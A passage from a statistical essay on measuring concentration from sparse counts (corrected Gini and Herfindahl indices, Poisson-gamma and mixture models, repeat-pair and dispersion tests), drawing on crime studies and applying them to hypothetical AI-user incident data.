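| Neighbourhood | 0.44 | 0.44 | 38% | 38% |

When all units are included, the smaller the unit, the more concentrated crime is. Excluding the crime-free units moves addresses from most concentrated to least, and the ranking no longer follows unit size. About 83% of the city's 115,769 addresses had no crime, and these zeros account for most of the addresses' index of 0.90.

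The same reversal appears when Eck and colleagues compare reviews of crime among victims, offenders and places. Including those with no crimes, the top 10% account for 74% of crimes among victims, 66% among offenders and 64% among places. Among those with at least one crime, the figures are 35%, 41% and 42%. Victims, the group with the highest share of zeros, move from the most concentrated group to the least.

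Eck and colleagues think the figure for addresses is low because crime there is rare, and most addresses with any crime have exactly one. They expect that ten years of data would make the address curve look more like the others.

Vila and Saulo give the positive-only coefficient for units of equal risk as a formula with an integral. The split of the Gini coefficient into zeros and the rest leads to the same values more simply:

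G₊ = (G − e^(−λ)) / (1 − e^(−λ))

This is about λ/2 for small λ and never exceeds about 0.29, so all four positive-only coefficients from Cincinnati are too high for equally risky units. Their order is much harder to interpret because each has a different chance value.

In *Re-Examining the Law of Crime Concentration*, an earlier version of the same work, Chalfin, Kaplan and Cuellar (2020) show by simulation that leaving out street segments with no crime does not remove all the concentration that arises by chance. When they scattered 1,000 crimes at random over 1,000 segments, 12% of the segments with any crime accounted for a quarter of the total. A researcher who expected that share to be 25% would report concentration that does not exist. Leaving out the crime-free segments worked well only when crimes were very rare or extremely common.

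Population A has a positive-only coefficient of 0.005 and B has one of 0.049. This tenfold difference is useful only if we know how many users had no incident, because the chance value depends on λ, and therefore on N. A developer who keeps a list of flagged accounts but no count of the others would have to estimate λ from the list, as Vila and Saulo do in their simulations, where each sample contains only units with at least one event.

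In B the list would have about 949 users, of whom 900 had one incident, 45 had two and 3 had three. They average 1.054 incidents each, which the Poisson distribution without its zeros matches at λ = 0.107. For equal risk at that λ, the distribution predicts 899 users with one incident, 48 with two and 2 with three, and a coefficient of 0.049. Because the fit is nearly perfect, the list looks as though it came from about 9,400 users with identical risks, but it came from 100,000 users with very different ones. The evidence for concentration in B is that so many users had no incident while others had several, and this method discards the count of users with no incident.

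### Removing the bias from the Herfindahl index

The Herfindahl index needs a different repair, because its excess comes from the number of incidents. Let pᵢ be unit i's share of the total underlying risk, and let η = Σ pᵢ² be the Herfindahl index of those shares, which is what one would like to know. When risks differ, η takes the place of 1/N in the expected index:

E[HHI] = 1/M + (1 − 1/M) η

Solving for η gives an estimate that is right on average:

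η̂ = (M × HHI − 1)/(M − 1) = Σ xⱼ(xⱼ − 1) / (M(M − 1))

This is the second of the two formulas for repeat pairs given with the table of ten places. The numerator is twice the number of pairs of incidents that share a unit, and the denominator is twice the number of pairs that M incidents can form. For this reason, Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, calls it "almost obvious" that the formula is unbiased. Simpson adds that it remains unbiased when the number of incidents is random, as long as one leaves out samples with fewer than two incidents. Yule had used nearly the same quantity in 1944 to study writers' vocabulary, with words in place of species.

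Hall (2005), in *Note on the Bias in the Herfindahl Based on Count Data*, brought the problem to the attention of economists who study patents, many of which receive only a few citations. Hall's abstract describes the index as "biased downward" when counts are small, but the HHI itself is biased upward. With two incidents among ten equally risky units, for example, the HHI is 0.5 nine times in ten, when the incidents fall on different units, and 1 otherwise. The average is 0.55, far above the true value of 0.10.

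The description does fit 1 − HHI, which patent researchers use to measure how widely a patent's citations are spread over fields of technology. In the example, 1 − HHI averages 0.45, but the true value is 0.90. Multiplying 1 − HHI by M/(M − 1) removes the bias. The corrected HHI in the example is 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise, so its average is exactly 0.10.

The corrected index averages 0.00001 for population A and 0.00011 for B. These are the indices of the underlying risks, and they stay the same for any length of observation. The index is 1/N under equal risk, so multiplying by N makes it easier to read and gives 1 for A and 11 for B.

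In the example with ten units, the corrected index is right on average, but no single result is close to 0.10. The developer with a million users and five incidents a month would almost always get a corrected index of 0, which is lower than any real population can have. The reciprocal, the equivalent number of equal units, is undefined at 0. About once in 100,000 months, two of the five incidents would fall on the same user by chance, and the index would jump to 0.1. The number of incidents needed for a stable estimate is a question of statistical power.

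### Subtracting the result of a random reassignment

Simulation can also provide the baseline. Bernasco and Steenbeek describe how Johnson and colleagues randomly reassigned burglaries to places 99 times and used the average Lorenz curve in place of the diagonal. Bernasco and Steenbeek preferred their own line because it is simpler to calculate, but only the simulated curve allows for repeat burglaries that happen by chance.

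Chalfin and colleagues apply the idea to a top share, read in the other direction. They take the smallest percentage of street segments that accounts for a quarter of the crimes, calculate the same percentage after reassigning the crimes at random, and subtract:

marginal concentration = share of segments needed at random − share needed in fact

A higher value means more concentration, and the average is 0 when all units have equal risk. The analysis uses public records from New York, Chicago and Philadelphia, which have 119,467, 56,338 and 41,009 street segments, and leaves out crimes at intersections. Each cell below gives the percentage needed at random, the percentage actually needed, and the published difference in percentage points. Because of rounding, the published difference is sometimes 0.1 points away from the difference between the two percentages shown.

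| Crime | New York | Chicago | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 14.8 / 1.2 / **13.7** | 18.3 / 2.7 / **15.6** | 16.8 / 2.1 / **14.6** |
| Larceny | 9.7 / 0.4 / **9.2** | 12.7 / 1.2 / **11.5** | 11.1 / 0.6 / **10.5** |
| Assault | 7.3 / 0.9 / **6.4** | 13.5 / 2.2 / **11.3** | 10.9 / 1.9 / **9.0** |
| Robbery | 2.9 / 0.8 / **2.1** | 6.3 / 1.8 / **4.5** | 3.4 / 0.9 / **2.5** |
| Car theft | 2.1 / 1.1 / **1.0** | 7.0 / 3.1 / **3.9** | 3.1 / 1.4 / **1.7** |
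| Murder | 0.1 / 0.1 / **0** | 0.6 / 0.4 / **0.2** | 0.4 / 0.3 / **0.1** |

For all crimes combined, the three cities have similar values, whether the measure covers a quarter of the crimes or half of them (30.1, 31.3 and 29.6 points for half). Chalfin and colleagues conclude that crime as a whole is highly concentrated, but less than earlier studies suggested, that robbery and car theft are only very slightly concentrated, and that murder is "effectively unconcentrated".

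The conclusions about the rarer crimes do not follow, because marginal concentration can never exceed the share of segments needed at random. For robbery in New York that share is 2.9%, so marginal concentration could not have exceeded 2.9 points even if every robbery had happened on one street. The actual robberies needed less than a third as many segments as random ones. Marginal concentration is higher for car theft in Chicago (3.9 points) than for robbery in Philadelphia (2.5 points), although car theft needed a little under half as many segments as chance would require and robbery needed about a quarter.

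Murder is the clearest case. Chalfin and colleagues' figures show that murders are concentrated, although they caution that very sparse data may fail to reveal concentration that exists. Among New York segments with at least one murder, 21.2% account for a quarter of the murders. That share would be 25% if no segment had more than one. The gap implies that about one murder in 21 happened on a segment that had already had one. Chance would produce about one in 57, even counting all 4,207 murders of the thirteen years together. Some of the repeats may be double murders, which are single events with two victims.

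The citywide percentages must cover a shorter period. If 4,207 murders were scattered at random, a quarter of them would take up 0.8% of the segments, not 0.1%. The paper's figures for separate police precincts do fit the full thirteen years. In the average New York precinct, a quarter of the murders took up 0.6% of the segments, compared with 1.2% if the murders were reassigned at random.

Frequent crimes distort the comparison too. Chalfin and colleagues compare Bayside, a quiet residential part of Queens, with southern Midtown Manhattan, and find crime far more concentrated in Midtown (22.5 points) than in Bayside (13.7). The actual shares needed are similar, 2.1% of segments in Bayside and 1.3% in Midtown. Eight of the 8.8 points between them come from the random shares, about 15.8% in Bayside and 23.8% in Midtown. These differ because Midtown has 461 crimes per segment and Bayside fewer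 than eight, and a random scatter of so many crimes is nearly even.

Population A has a marginal concentration of 0 at every length of observation. The other corrections can give this result only if N is known. Population B's risks are extremely unequal, but its marginal concentration starts at 0.05 points, which would appear as 0 in a table with one decimal. It reaches 6.5 points after a hundred periods and about 24 in the long run.

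### Repeat pairs

In sparse counts hardly any unit has more than two incidents. Suppose that none does, and let R again be the number of repeat pairs. The incidents then fall on M − R units, of which R have two. Putting K₁ = M − R and K₂ = R into the formula for the adjusted Gini coefficient gives

G_adj = 1 − ((M − R)² + R²)/M² ≈ 2R/M

and the corrected Herfindahl index is

η̂ = 2R / (M(M − 1))

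The Gini coefficient is built on differences between units and the Herfindahl index on squared shares, but for sparse counts, both corrected indices are based on the number of repeat pairs and differ only in the divisor. The adjusted Gini coefficient is approximately the corrected Herfindahl index multiplied by M − 1, so it grows as incidents accumulate, while the corrected Herfindahl index does not.

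The other two corrections simplify in the same way. The positive-only Gini coefficient is about R/M, half the adjusted Gini coefficient. Marginal concentration is (R − R₀)/N, where R₀ = M(M − 1)/(2N) is the number of repeat pairs expected by chance. Because of the division by N, marginal concentration approaches zero as the number of units grows.

These are the values for the two populations over the three observation lengths. The approximations hold in the one-period columns and get worse as counts rise.

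| Measure | A, 1 period | A, 10 periods | A, 100 periods | B, 1 period | B, 10 periods | B, 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted Gini | 0.010 | 0.092 | 0.524 | 0.098 | 0.504 | 0.901 |
| Positive-only Gini | 0.005 | 0.046 | 0.247 | 0.049 | 0.259 | 0.536 |
| Corrected HHI × N | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Marginal concentration (points) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 6.5 |

Only the third row passes both tests. Multiplying the corrected Herfindahl index by N gives R/R₀, the number of repeat pairs divided by the number expected from chance. A developer can calculate it from the published numbers of units, incidents and repeat pairs. B has about 55 repeat pairs and chance would produce five, which gives a ratio of 11. This ratio stays the same however long one observes.

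However, the ratio does not determine the Lorenz curve of the underlying risk. In a third population, one user in eleven carries all the risk, in equal parts, and the ratio is also 11. The riskiest 1% of its users carry 11% of the risk, compared with just under a quarter in B, so suspending them would prevent less than half as many incidents. Estimating a top share from repeat pairs therefore requires an assumption about how risk varies between units, such as the gamma distribution used for B.

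## Estimating the concentration of risk behind the counts

One can estimate how the underlying risk varies between units, then compute the Lorenz curve and Gini coefficient of those risks, instead of correcting an index of the counts. Mohler and colleagues argue that the law of crime concentration should describe these long-run rates. A successful method would give a Gini coefficient of 0 for population A and 0.883 for population B, however short the observation period.

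Nobody observes the risks, so any such method needs a model that connects them to the counts. The two models from criminology described below both assume that each unit's risk stays constant and that one incident does not make another more likely. They differ in their assumptions about how risk varies between units.

### The Poisson–gamma method

Mohler and colleagues assume that the risks follow a gamma distribution, as they do in population B. The counts then follow a negative binomial distribution:

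P(x) = [Γ(x + k) / (x! Γ(k))] × (k/(k + λ))ᵏ × (λ/(k + λ))ˣ

Here x is a unit's count and k is the shape of the gamma distribution, which is smaller the more unequal the risks are. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the negative binomial to the counts by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values of λ and k that make the observed counts most probable. For λ the answer is simply M/N. There is no formula for k, but standard statistical software finds it numerically.
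2. Take the gamma distribution with that k. Its scale can be anything, because multiplying every risk by the same factor changes no unit's share.
3. Compute the Lorenz curve of this gamma distribution, either by numerical integration or by drawing a random risk for each unit and ranking the results.

The many zeros no longer distort the curve, because a gamma distribution gives every unit some risk, however small. For the Gini coefficient there is a closed formula, a shorter form of the one given for population B:

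G = Γ(k + ½) / (√π Γ(k + 1))

| Shape k | Repeat pairs, relative to chance | Gini of risk | Risk carried by top 5% | Risk carried by top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.883 | 61% | 24% |
| 0.334 | 4 | 0.713 | 34% | 11% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 20% | 6% |

The second column shows where the method gets its information. The variance of a gamma distribution with mean λ is λ²/k, which makes the expected number of repeat pairs 1 + 1/k times what chance would produce. Turned round, this gives

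k ≈ 1 / (R/R₀ − 1)

where R/R₀ is again the number of repeat pairs divided by the number expected from chance. For population B this ratio is 11, so k is 0.1 and the Gini coefficient is 0.883, as it should be. In sparse counts the fit has little else to go on. One number, R/R₀, sets k, and the gamma assumption supplies the rest of the Lorenz curve.

The method is therefore unstable when there are few repeat pairs. In population A, chance produces five pairs on average, but eight or more about 13% of the time. With eight pairs, the estimates are k = 1.7 and a Gini coefficient of 0.41, even though all users have the same risk. With five pairs or fewer, the best fit is an infinite k, which means equal risk and a coefficient of 0.

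### Tests on simulated cells and on Chicago's homicides

Mohler and colleagues simulated crimes in 1,000 places. The raw share of crimes in the top 5% of places came near its true value only after several thousand crimes, while the Poisson–gamma estimate was close after a few hundred. The true Gini coefficient was 0.54. The ordinary coefficient started near 1, while the adjusted one started too low, then rose to match the ordinary one and was too high before it settled. The test favoured the Poisson–gamma estimate because the simulated risks followed a gamma distribution, as that estimate assumes.

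Homicides in Chicago are a harder case. Fitted to all 8,911 homicides, the model gives k = 0.334 and a Gini coefficient of 0.71. The ordinary coefficient was still above that after 17 years of data. The model gives what the paper calls the top 5% of squares a share of about 15% of homicides, both for single years and for the whole period, while raw yearly counts give 35%.

The label "top 5%" cannot be right for the raw figure, and it does not fit the model's figure either. Under a gamma distribution with k = 0.334, the top 5% of squares hold 34% of the risk, and the top 1.5%, or about 98 squares, hold 15%. Both published figures probably describe a group of about that size. The comparison between them still holds and shows that chance more than doubles the apparent share in a single year.

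Mohler and colleagues also measured how the error shrinks as homicides accumulate. They put the homicides in random order 200 times, applied three estimators to the first 50, 100 and so on, and compared the results with a benchmark. The second estimator, a Poisson mixture, assumes a few groups of squares with a different rate in each. These are the average errors, as a percentage of the benchmark:

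| Homicides used | Raw share | Poisson mixture | Poisson–gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 585% | 214% | 72% |
| 100 | 585% | 108% | 38% |
| 200 | 279% | 41% | 21% |
| 400 | 139% | 8% | 11% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 10% | 5% |

With 50 or 100 homicides, the raw share is always 100%, because there are too few homicides to fill the top group. Both models do far better, though neither is accurate with 50 homicides. An underestimate can't be off by more than 100%, so the mixture's average error of 214% must come mostly from overestimates. The mixture was the most accurate of the three only between 300 and 450 homicides.

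The benchmark is the raw share in the full dataset, not the true share of risk, which is unknown. This raw share is 14.6%, since 100% is 585% above it. With only 1.37 homicides per square, some of the concentration in the full dataset is due to chance. If the fitted gamma distribution were exactly right, the top 1.5% of squares would have about 16% of the recorded homicides and 15% of the risk. The effect is small here, but it means that the table measures how quickly each method agrees with a long raw count that is itself slightly biased.

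### A few groups instead of a curve

The Poisson mixture comes from Prieto Curiel and Bishop (2016), in *A measure of the concentration of rare events*. They divide the units into a small number of groups, with one rate for everyone in a group, and let maximum likelihood choose the number of groups, their sizes and their rates. Their rare event concentration coefficient, or RECC, is the Gini coefficient of those rates:

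RECC = Σᵢ Σⱼ qᵢ qⱼ |λᵢ − λⱼ| / (2 Σᵢ qᵢ λᵢ)

where qᵢ is the fraction of units in group i and λᵢ is the group's rate. If one group fits best, the coefficient is 0. If there are two groups and one has a rate of zero, the coefficient equals the size of that group.

Prieto Curiel and Bishop applied it to a Dutch survey from 1993 that asked 39,849 households about burglaries. About 92% had had none in the year. The mixture has five groups:

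| Share of houses | Burglaries per house per year |
|---|---|
| 58.2% | 0 |
| 24.3% | 0.11 |
| 15.8% | 0.30 |
| about 1.7% | 1.79 |
| 0.03% | 7.93 |

By this estimate, more than a third of the households with no burglary were at some risk and escaped by chance. The Gini coefficient is 0.936 for the counts and 0.764 for the rates.

Seventeen houses had six or more burglaries. If they had had none, the RECC would fall from 0.764 to 0.709, while the ordinary Gini coefficient would fall only from 0.936 to 0.935. Prieto Curiel and Bishop count this sensitivity as an advantage, because the change in who suffers crime is real and the ordinary coefficient barely changes. But it also means that 0.04% of the households noticeably affect the result. Chance would determine whether a smaller survey included any such houses.

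A gamma distribution fitted to the same counts has a shape of about 0.18 and a Gini coefficient of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for the mixture. The mixture fits the data better. The gamma model predicts about 543 houses with exactly two burglaries and seven with six or more, whereas the survey found 448 and 17. However, this comparison draws on a large Dutch survey, with more than 4,000 burglaries and 669 houses burgled at least twice.

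When Prieto Curiel tried the measures on simulated populations with equal risk, the Poisson–gamma coefficient was unstable at low crime rates and showed concentration that did not exist. The RECC, with some noise, stayed close to zero throughout. It was the only measure to pass the test, but an estimator that always returned zero would also have passed, because every population had equal risk. The test shows that the RECC rarely indicates false concentration, but it does not show whether the RECC can detect true concentration in sparse data. The Chicago results for 50 and 100 homicides suggest that its estimates can be very inaccurate when data are sparse. *A novel rare event approach to measure the randomness and concentration*, which applies the coefficient to road accidents, describes it as comparable between periods, cities and types of accident. That is true only if the counts contain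 enough information to determine the groups.

### Different risks behind the same counts

They usually don't in sparse counts. The next table compares population B with two others, each also with 100,000 users and an average of 1,000 incidents. In population C, one-eleventh of users share all the risk equally. In population D, every user carries some risk, but 1% carry 32% of it and the other 99% share the rest equally.

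| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with no incident | 99,051 | 99,053 | 99,050 |
| Users with one | 900 | 896 | 905 |
| Users with two | 45 | 49 | 40 |
| Users with three | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Users with four or more | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Repeat pairs | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Gini of risk | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Risk carried by top 1% | 24% | 11% | 32% |
| Risk carried by top 0.1% | 4.2% | 1.1% | 3.2% |

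The expected counts are so similar that a developer with one period of data could not tell B from either of the others, because the number of users with two incidents would vary by about seven from chance alone. The risks, however, are very different. D has by far the lowest Gini coefficient, yet its top 1% of users have the largest share of the risk. Its coefficient is low because the other 99% each have a small risk, about 0.007 incidents per period, while most users in C have no risk. A user with a risk of 0.007 has no incident in more than 99% of periods, so this difference hardly shows in the counts.

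The Poisson–gamma method would give a Gini coefficient of about 0.88 and a top 1% share of about 24% for all three populations. Those estimates are right for B, because its risks follow a gamma distribution. For C the top share would be twice the true value, and for D the Gini coefficient would be nearly three times the true value. Mixture models do not solve the problem either. C and D both consist of two groups with one rate each, which is the kind of model the RECC uses, and their Gini coefficients are 0.91 and 0.31. Which of such different answers the fit gave would depend on whether two users or four happened to have three incidents.

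Epidemiologists have met the same difficulty with superspreading, where a few patients infect many others. In *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions*, Kremer, Torneri and colleagues (2021) fitted four distributions of risk to contact-tracing data and estimated the share of patients responsible for 80% of transmission. For Hong Kong, where patients infected 0.58 others on average, the gamma distribution gave 28.8% and the lognormal 33.2%. For Rwanda, where the average was 0.26, the figures were 32.3% and 38.9%. The lognormal fitted slightly better in both places, but not by enough to rule out the gamma.

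These percentages describe the patients' underlying tendency to infect others. Kremer and colleagues also calculated the share of patients behind 80% of the actual infections, which includes the effect of chance. For Hong Kong, the two models gave 19.1% and 19.5%. Their estimates for the counts are close because both models were fitted to the counts, but their estimates of the underlying risks differ. A good fit to the counts is therefore weak evidence for a model's Lorenz curve of risk. In AI research, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same kind of assumption, that an attack's success probability follows a beta distribution.

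### What sparse counts do determine

Some properties of the distribution of risk across units can be estimated without assuming its shape. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows which ones when each unit has t yes-or-no observations. One observation per unit is enough to estimate the average risk. Two are enough for the average squared risk, because a unit with risk p has incidents in both with probability p². Estimating the average cubed risk takes three, and so on. The paper proves that t observations per unit carry no information beyond the first t of these averages, called moments. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, t was 1, so the 34 severe flags can be used to estimate the average risk per task but not how risk varies between tasks.

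They also prove that more units cannot make up for this, because the worst-case error in the estimated distribution of risk is at least 1/(4t) however many there are. This error is the average gap between the true and estimated risks once both lists are in order. For people whose flu infections were recorded for five years, the bound is 0.05, or five percentage points. It is of little use for rare incidents, where guessing zero risk for everyone would be wrong by only λ on average. An estimate can be very accurate by this standard and still get the top share of the risk completely wrong.

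Repeat pairs provide the second moment, and with it the variance of the risks. This puts a ceiling on any top share. Let V = R/R₀ − 1, the variance of the risks divided by the square of their mean, and let s be the share of risk that the top fraction p of units carries. The difference between those units and the rest contributes (s − p)²/(p(1 − p)) to V, and it cannot contribute more than the whole. Therefore

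s ≤ p + √(p(1 − p)V)

V is 10 in populations B, C and D, so their top 1% can carry at most 32% of the risk and their top 0.1% at most 10%. D reaches the 32% limit. The mean and variance give no useful lower limit, since a few extremely risky users could account for nearly all of the variance and still carry only a small share of the total risk. Such users would have very high counts, so the numbers of units with three or more incidents narrow the range if there are enough such units.

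In *Audits as Evidence*, Kline and Walters (2019) turn this idea into a general method for studying hiring discrimination. They use experiments that send each employer a few fictitious applications, some with distinctively white names and some with distinctively Black ones, and record who gets a call back. Two applications of each kind are enough to estimate how much discrimination varies between employers, but not its full distribution. Kline and Walters therefore consider all distributions, on a fine grid of probabilities, that would reproduce the observed callbacks. They then use linear programming, an optimisation technique, to find the highest and lowest values these distributions allow for the quantity of interest. For AI incidents, that quantity could be the share of risk carried by users whose incident rate is above a given level.

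Their results show how much an assumed shape can change the estimate. In one experiment with about 2,300 job listings, the bounds imply that at least 85% of the employers who called back both white applicants and neither Black applicant were discriminating. A model with only two types of employer, which also took the applicants' other characteristics into account, put the probability that such an employer was discriminating at 62%. This is below the lower bound, even though the model fitted the callbacks well.

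The total risk of the users who have had an incident is useful in practice and can be estimated without assuming a shape for the risk distribution. By the Poisson property used earlier, k·P(k) = λ·P(k − 1), this total equals the expected number of incidents on users with two or more. Its estimate is M − n₁, where n₁ is the number of users with exactly one incident. This gives 1,000 − 900 = 100 for B, 104 for C and 95 for D. Suspending every user with an incident would therefore prevent about as many future incidents in C and D as in B, and a developer can know this without knowing what share of the risk the top 1% of users carry.

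The Good–Turing estimator is a familiar example of this kind of calculation. It uses the number of items seen once or twice to estimate how common items are. *Besting Good--Turing* (2025) argues for a Poisson mixture fitted by maximum likelihood instead. *Poisson empirical Bayes estimation of sums of random variables via minimum-distance methods* (2026) derives limits on how accurately one can estimate sums of underlying rates, and tests its estimators on risks with several different shapes. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of the Mean of a Function* (2026) considers data that do not fully determine the distribution of risk, and cites earlier work in which estimates of some averages over such a distribution were surprisingly good. These results do not make a top share easy to estimate, but they suggest first asking which quantity a decision depends on.

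### More units or more observations

Poisson counts have no upper limit, so with enough users some will have three incidents, some four and so on, and these higher counts give information about the higher moments. As *Canonical Estimation in a Rare-Events Regime* (2011) notes, the distribution of the counts completely determines the distribution of the risks. Data from infinitely many users would therefore distinguish between B, C and D, even at λ = 0.01.

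With a finite number, progress is extremely slow. *Nonparametric estimation of mixing densities for discrete distributions* shows that, for smooth distributions of risk, the best achievable squared error shrinks in proportion to

(log N / log log N)^(−2α)

where α measures how smooth the distribution is. With α = 1, going from 100,000 users to 100 million would reduce the squared error by less than half. The distribution of the counts themselves is much easier to learn. Balabdaoui, Besdziek and Wang (2025), in *Parametric convergence rate of some nonparametric estimators*, construct estimators whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the same thousandfold increase would make it about 30 times smaller. A developer with a very large user base can thus predict precisely how many users will have two incidents next month and still be unsure how the risk is distributed among them.

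Assuming a few groups, as the RECC does, helps if the assumption is true. *Adaptivity of the NPMLE to finitely discrete mixing distributions in Gaussian/Poisson mixtures* (2026) proves that maximum likelihood then reaches the fast rate for both the distribution of the counts and the expected risk of a unit given its count. This holds even if the number of groups is unknown, provided that the risks have a known upper limit. The result doesn't extend to the top share of the risk.

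With few observations per unit, maximum likelihood without any assumed shape is also close to the best possible method, as *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) proves for yes-or-no observations. But the paper points out that many different distributions of risk can give exactly the same best fit. A program that prints only one of them, with its Lorenz curve, doesn't show that there are others. Reporting the highest and lowest values of the top share among all the distributions that fit the data would be more informative.

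Collecting more observations per unit improves an estimate of concentration much more than adding units does. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2021) estimates that the fifth of companies that discriminate most against Black applicants account for nearly half of the contacts those applicants lost. The estimate is based on more than 83,000 applications sent to only 108 employers, or about 770 each. The researchers also chose a modest cut-off, since the top fifth of 108 employers is about 22 companies, whereas the top 0.1% would be less than one.

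## How many incidents it takes to detect or compare concentration

Detecting that units differ in risk takes far fewer incidents than estimating how the risk is distributed. *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials* (Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2017) reviews both problems for counts spread over many categories. The number of observations needed to estimate every category's share is proportional to the number of categories, but testing whether the shares are equal takes only a number proportional to the square root of the number of categories. When counts are sparse, the evidence for such a test comes almost entirely from pairs of observations in the same category.

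### Repeat pairs and the birthday problem

If N users face equal risk, the expected number of repeat pairs among M incidents is R₀ = M(M − 1)/(2N). The same formula applies to the birthday problem. Twenty-three people form 253 pairs, so with 365 possible birthdays the expected number of pairs sharing a birthday is 0.69, and the chance of at least one is 51%. For incidents, the chance of a repeat reaches 50% after about 1.18 × √N incidents, which is about 370 for 100,000 users, 1,180 for a million and 11,800 for 100 million.

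If the units differ in risk, the expected number becomes

E[R] = R₀ (1 + CV²)

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the risks divided by their mean. (CV² is the V that set the ceiling on top shares.) This is the expectation behind the corrected Herfindahl index in another form, and Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, also start from it. Since CV² cannot be negative, differences in risk can only add repeats.

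With 1,000 incidents, populations A and B had about 5 and 55 repeat pairs. With 100 incidents there are a hundredth as many pairs of incidents, so A has 0.05 repeat pairs on average and B has 0.54. The most likely result in both is then no repeats, with a probability of 95% in A and 58% in B, so a developer who sees none has learned very little. A single repeat is more informative, because it would happen only about one time in 21 under equal risk and is several times as likely in B.

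One repeat is still weak evidence if the developer tracks many kinds of incident. A developer who tracks 20 kinds, with 100 incidents of each, should expect about one repeat by chance.

The number of repeat pairs grows with about the square of the number of incidents, so it increases faster than the length of the period studied. If all street segments in The Hague had equal risk, the 430 sexual offences of three years would produce 6.4 repeat pairs on average, while a single year with a third of those offences would produce 0.7. The 1,881 street robberies that Bernasco and Steenbeek report for the same three years would produce 123.

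### The dispersion test

The classical test for unequal risk is older than this way of counting pairs. Ronald Fisher's index of dispersion is the variance of the counts divided by their mean, which is 1 on average for Poisson counts and higher for overdispersed ones. Khurodze and Roberts (2025), in *A note on goodness of fit testing for the Poisson distribution*, work with a rescaled version:

ĉ − 1 = (variance/mean − 1)/mean

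Here ĉ is the average of x(x − 1) over all units, divided by the squared mean count. Since x(x − 1) is twice the number of repeat pairs on a unit with x incidents, ĉ is practically R/R₀, and ĉ − 1 estimates CV². For a large number of Poisson counts, the standard deviation of ĉ is √2/(λ√N). For 1,000 incidents among 100,000 users that is 0.45, compared with B's CV² of 10.

To get a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme under equal risk, the textbook method multiplies the index by N − 1 and compares it with a chi-square distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom. In terms of repeat pairs, the statistic is

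χ² = N − M + 2RN/M

and this shows what goes wrong in sparse data. The chi-square distribution is smooth, and for 100,000 users it has a mean of 99,999 and a standard deviation of 447. With 100 incidents, the statistic is 99,900 if there is no repeat and 101,900 if there is one. It cannot take any value in between. The approximation therefore gives a p-value of about 0.00001 for a single repeat, but the true probability is 0.048.

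With 1,000 incidents, both the steps (200 per repeat pair) and the error are smaller. A test at the nominal 5% level raises a false alarm in about 7% of cases. At the 0.1% level, which a developer might choose when checking many categories, the false alarm rate is about 0.55%, more than five times the nominal rate.

A common rule of thumb allows the approximation only if every unit has an expected count of at least five. Banić and Elezović (2025), in *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis*, calculated the exact distribution and found the rule too strict in some cases and too lax in others. With 348 observations in 348 bins, the expected count is only one, yet the approximate and exact cumulative probabilities differ by at most 0.02. This is because 174 pairs of observations are expected to share a bin, enough for the distribution to look smooth. With 55 observations in ten bins, which satisfies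 the rule, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 0.0001 is over 50% too high. *A family of consistent normally distributed tests for Poissonity* (2021) also reports that the false alarm rate of Fisher's test differs from its nominal level when the mean count is small.

Radiation biology has real data this sparse. Researchers irradiate blood samples and count the dicentrics, a type of damaged chromosome, in each cell. *A new inverse regression model applied to radiation biodosimetry* reports that at a dose of 1 gray, 2,231 cells had none, 54 had one and 2 had two. The index of dispersion is 1.044, which gives a score of 1.50 and a one-sided p-value of 0.07 under the usual normal approximation. But if 58 dicentrics were spread at random over 2,287 cells, an average of 0.72 pairs would share a cell, and the exact probability of two or more such pairs is 0.16.

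Balakrishnan and Wasserman recommend simulating the threshold instead of relying on an approximation. For repeat pairs, this takes four steps:

1. Assign each of the M incidents to a randomly chosen unit.
2. Count the repeat pairs.
3. Do this 10,000 times or more.
4. Take the fraction of runs with at least as many repeat pairs as the real data. This is the p-value.

When λ is very low, a Poisson distribution with mean R₀ gives nearly the same answer without simulation. Banić and Elezović calculate the answer exactly by adding the units one at a time and counting the arrangements that give each sum of squared counts. The computation grows as N × M⁴, so simulation is more practical for 1,000 incidents among 100,000 users.

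The number of pairs is not always the best statistic. *Instance-Optimal Uniformity Testing and Tracking* (Blanc, Canonne and Waingarten, 2025) shows that it does poorly when a single unit stands out and data are plentiful, and that checking each unit's count then works much better. The highest count can also be informative when data are sparse. With 1,000 incidents among 100,000 users of equal risk, a user with four incidents would turn up in about one period in 24,000. That user adds six pairs to the five or so expected by chance, but a total of 11 pairs is much weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.014. A developer can use both statistics but should choose the thresholds before looking at the data.

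### The square-root limit

In 2008, Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, asked how many observations it takes to detect that a distribution over N categories is not uniform. The departure from uniformity, ε, is the sum of the absolute differences between the true shares and 1/N. It ranges from 0 to almost 2. The answer is that M must be large compared with

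√N / ε²

Paninski's test uses the number of units with exactly one incident, which falls as repeats become more common. The number of repeat pairs exceeds R₀ by at least ε²R₀, because CV² is at least ε², and it varies randomly by about √R₀. The excess is therefore detectable only if ε²√R₀ is well above 1. Since √R₀ is approximately M/√(2N), M must be well above √(2N)/ε², so the number of incidents needed grows with the square root of N.

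Paninski also proves that no other test can work with fewer incidents. The proof pairs up the users and, in each pair, multiplies the risk of one, chosen at random, by 1 + ε and the risk of the other by 1 − ε. If ε is 1, an unknown half of the users carry all the risk. With 100 incidents among 100,000 users, Paninski's inequality implies that a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects this concentration at most 21% of the time. Counting repeat pairs detects it about 9% of the time. Without repeats, the data are a list of 100 different users, which looks the same whichever half carries the risk.

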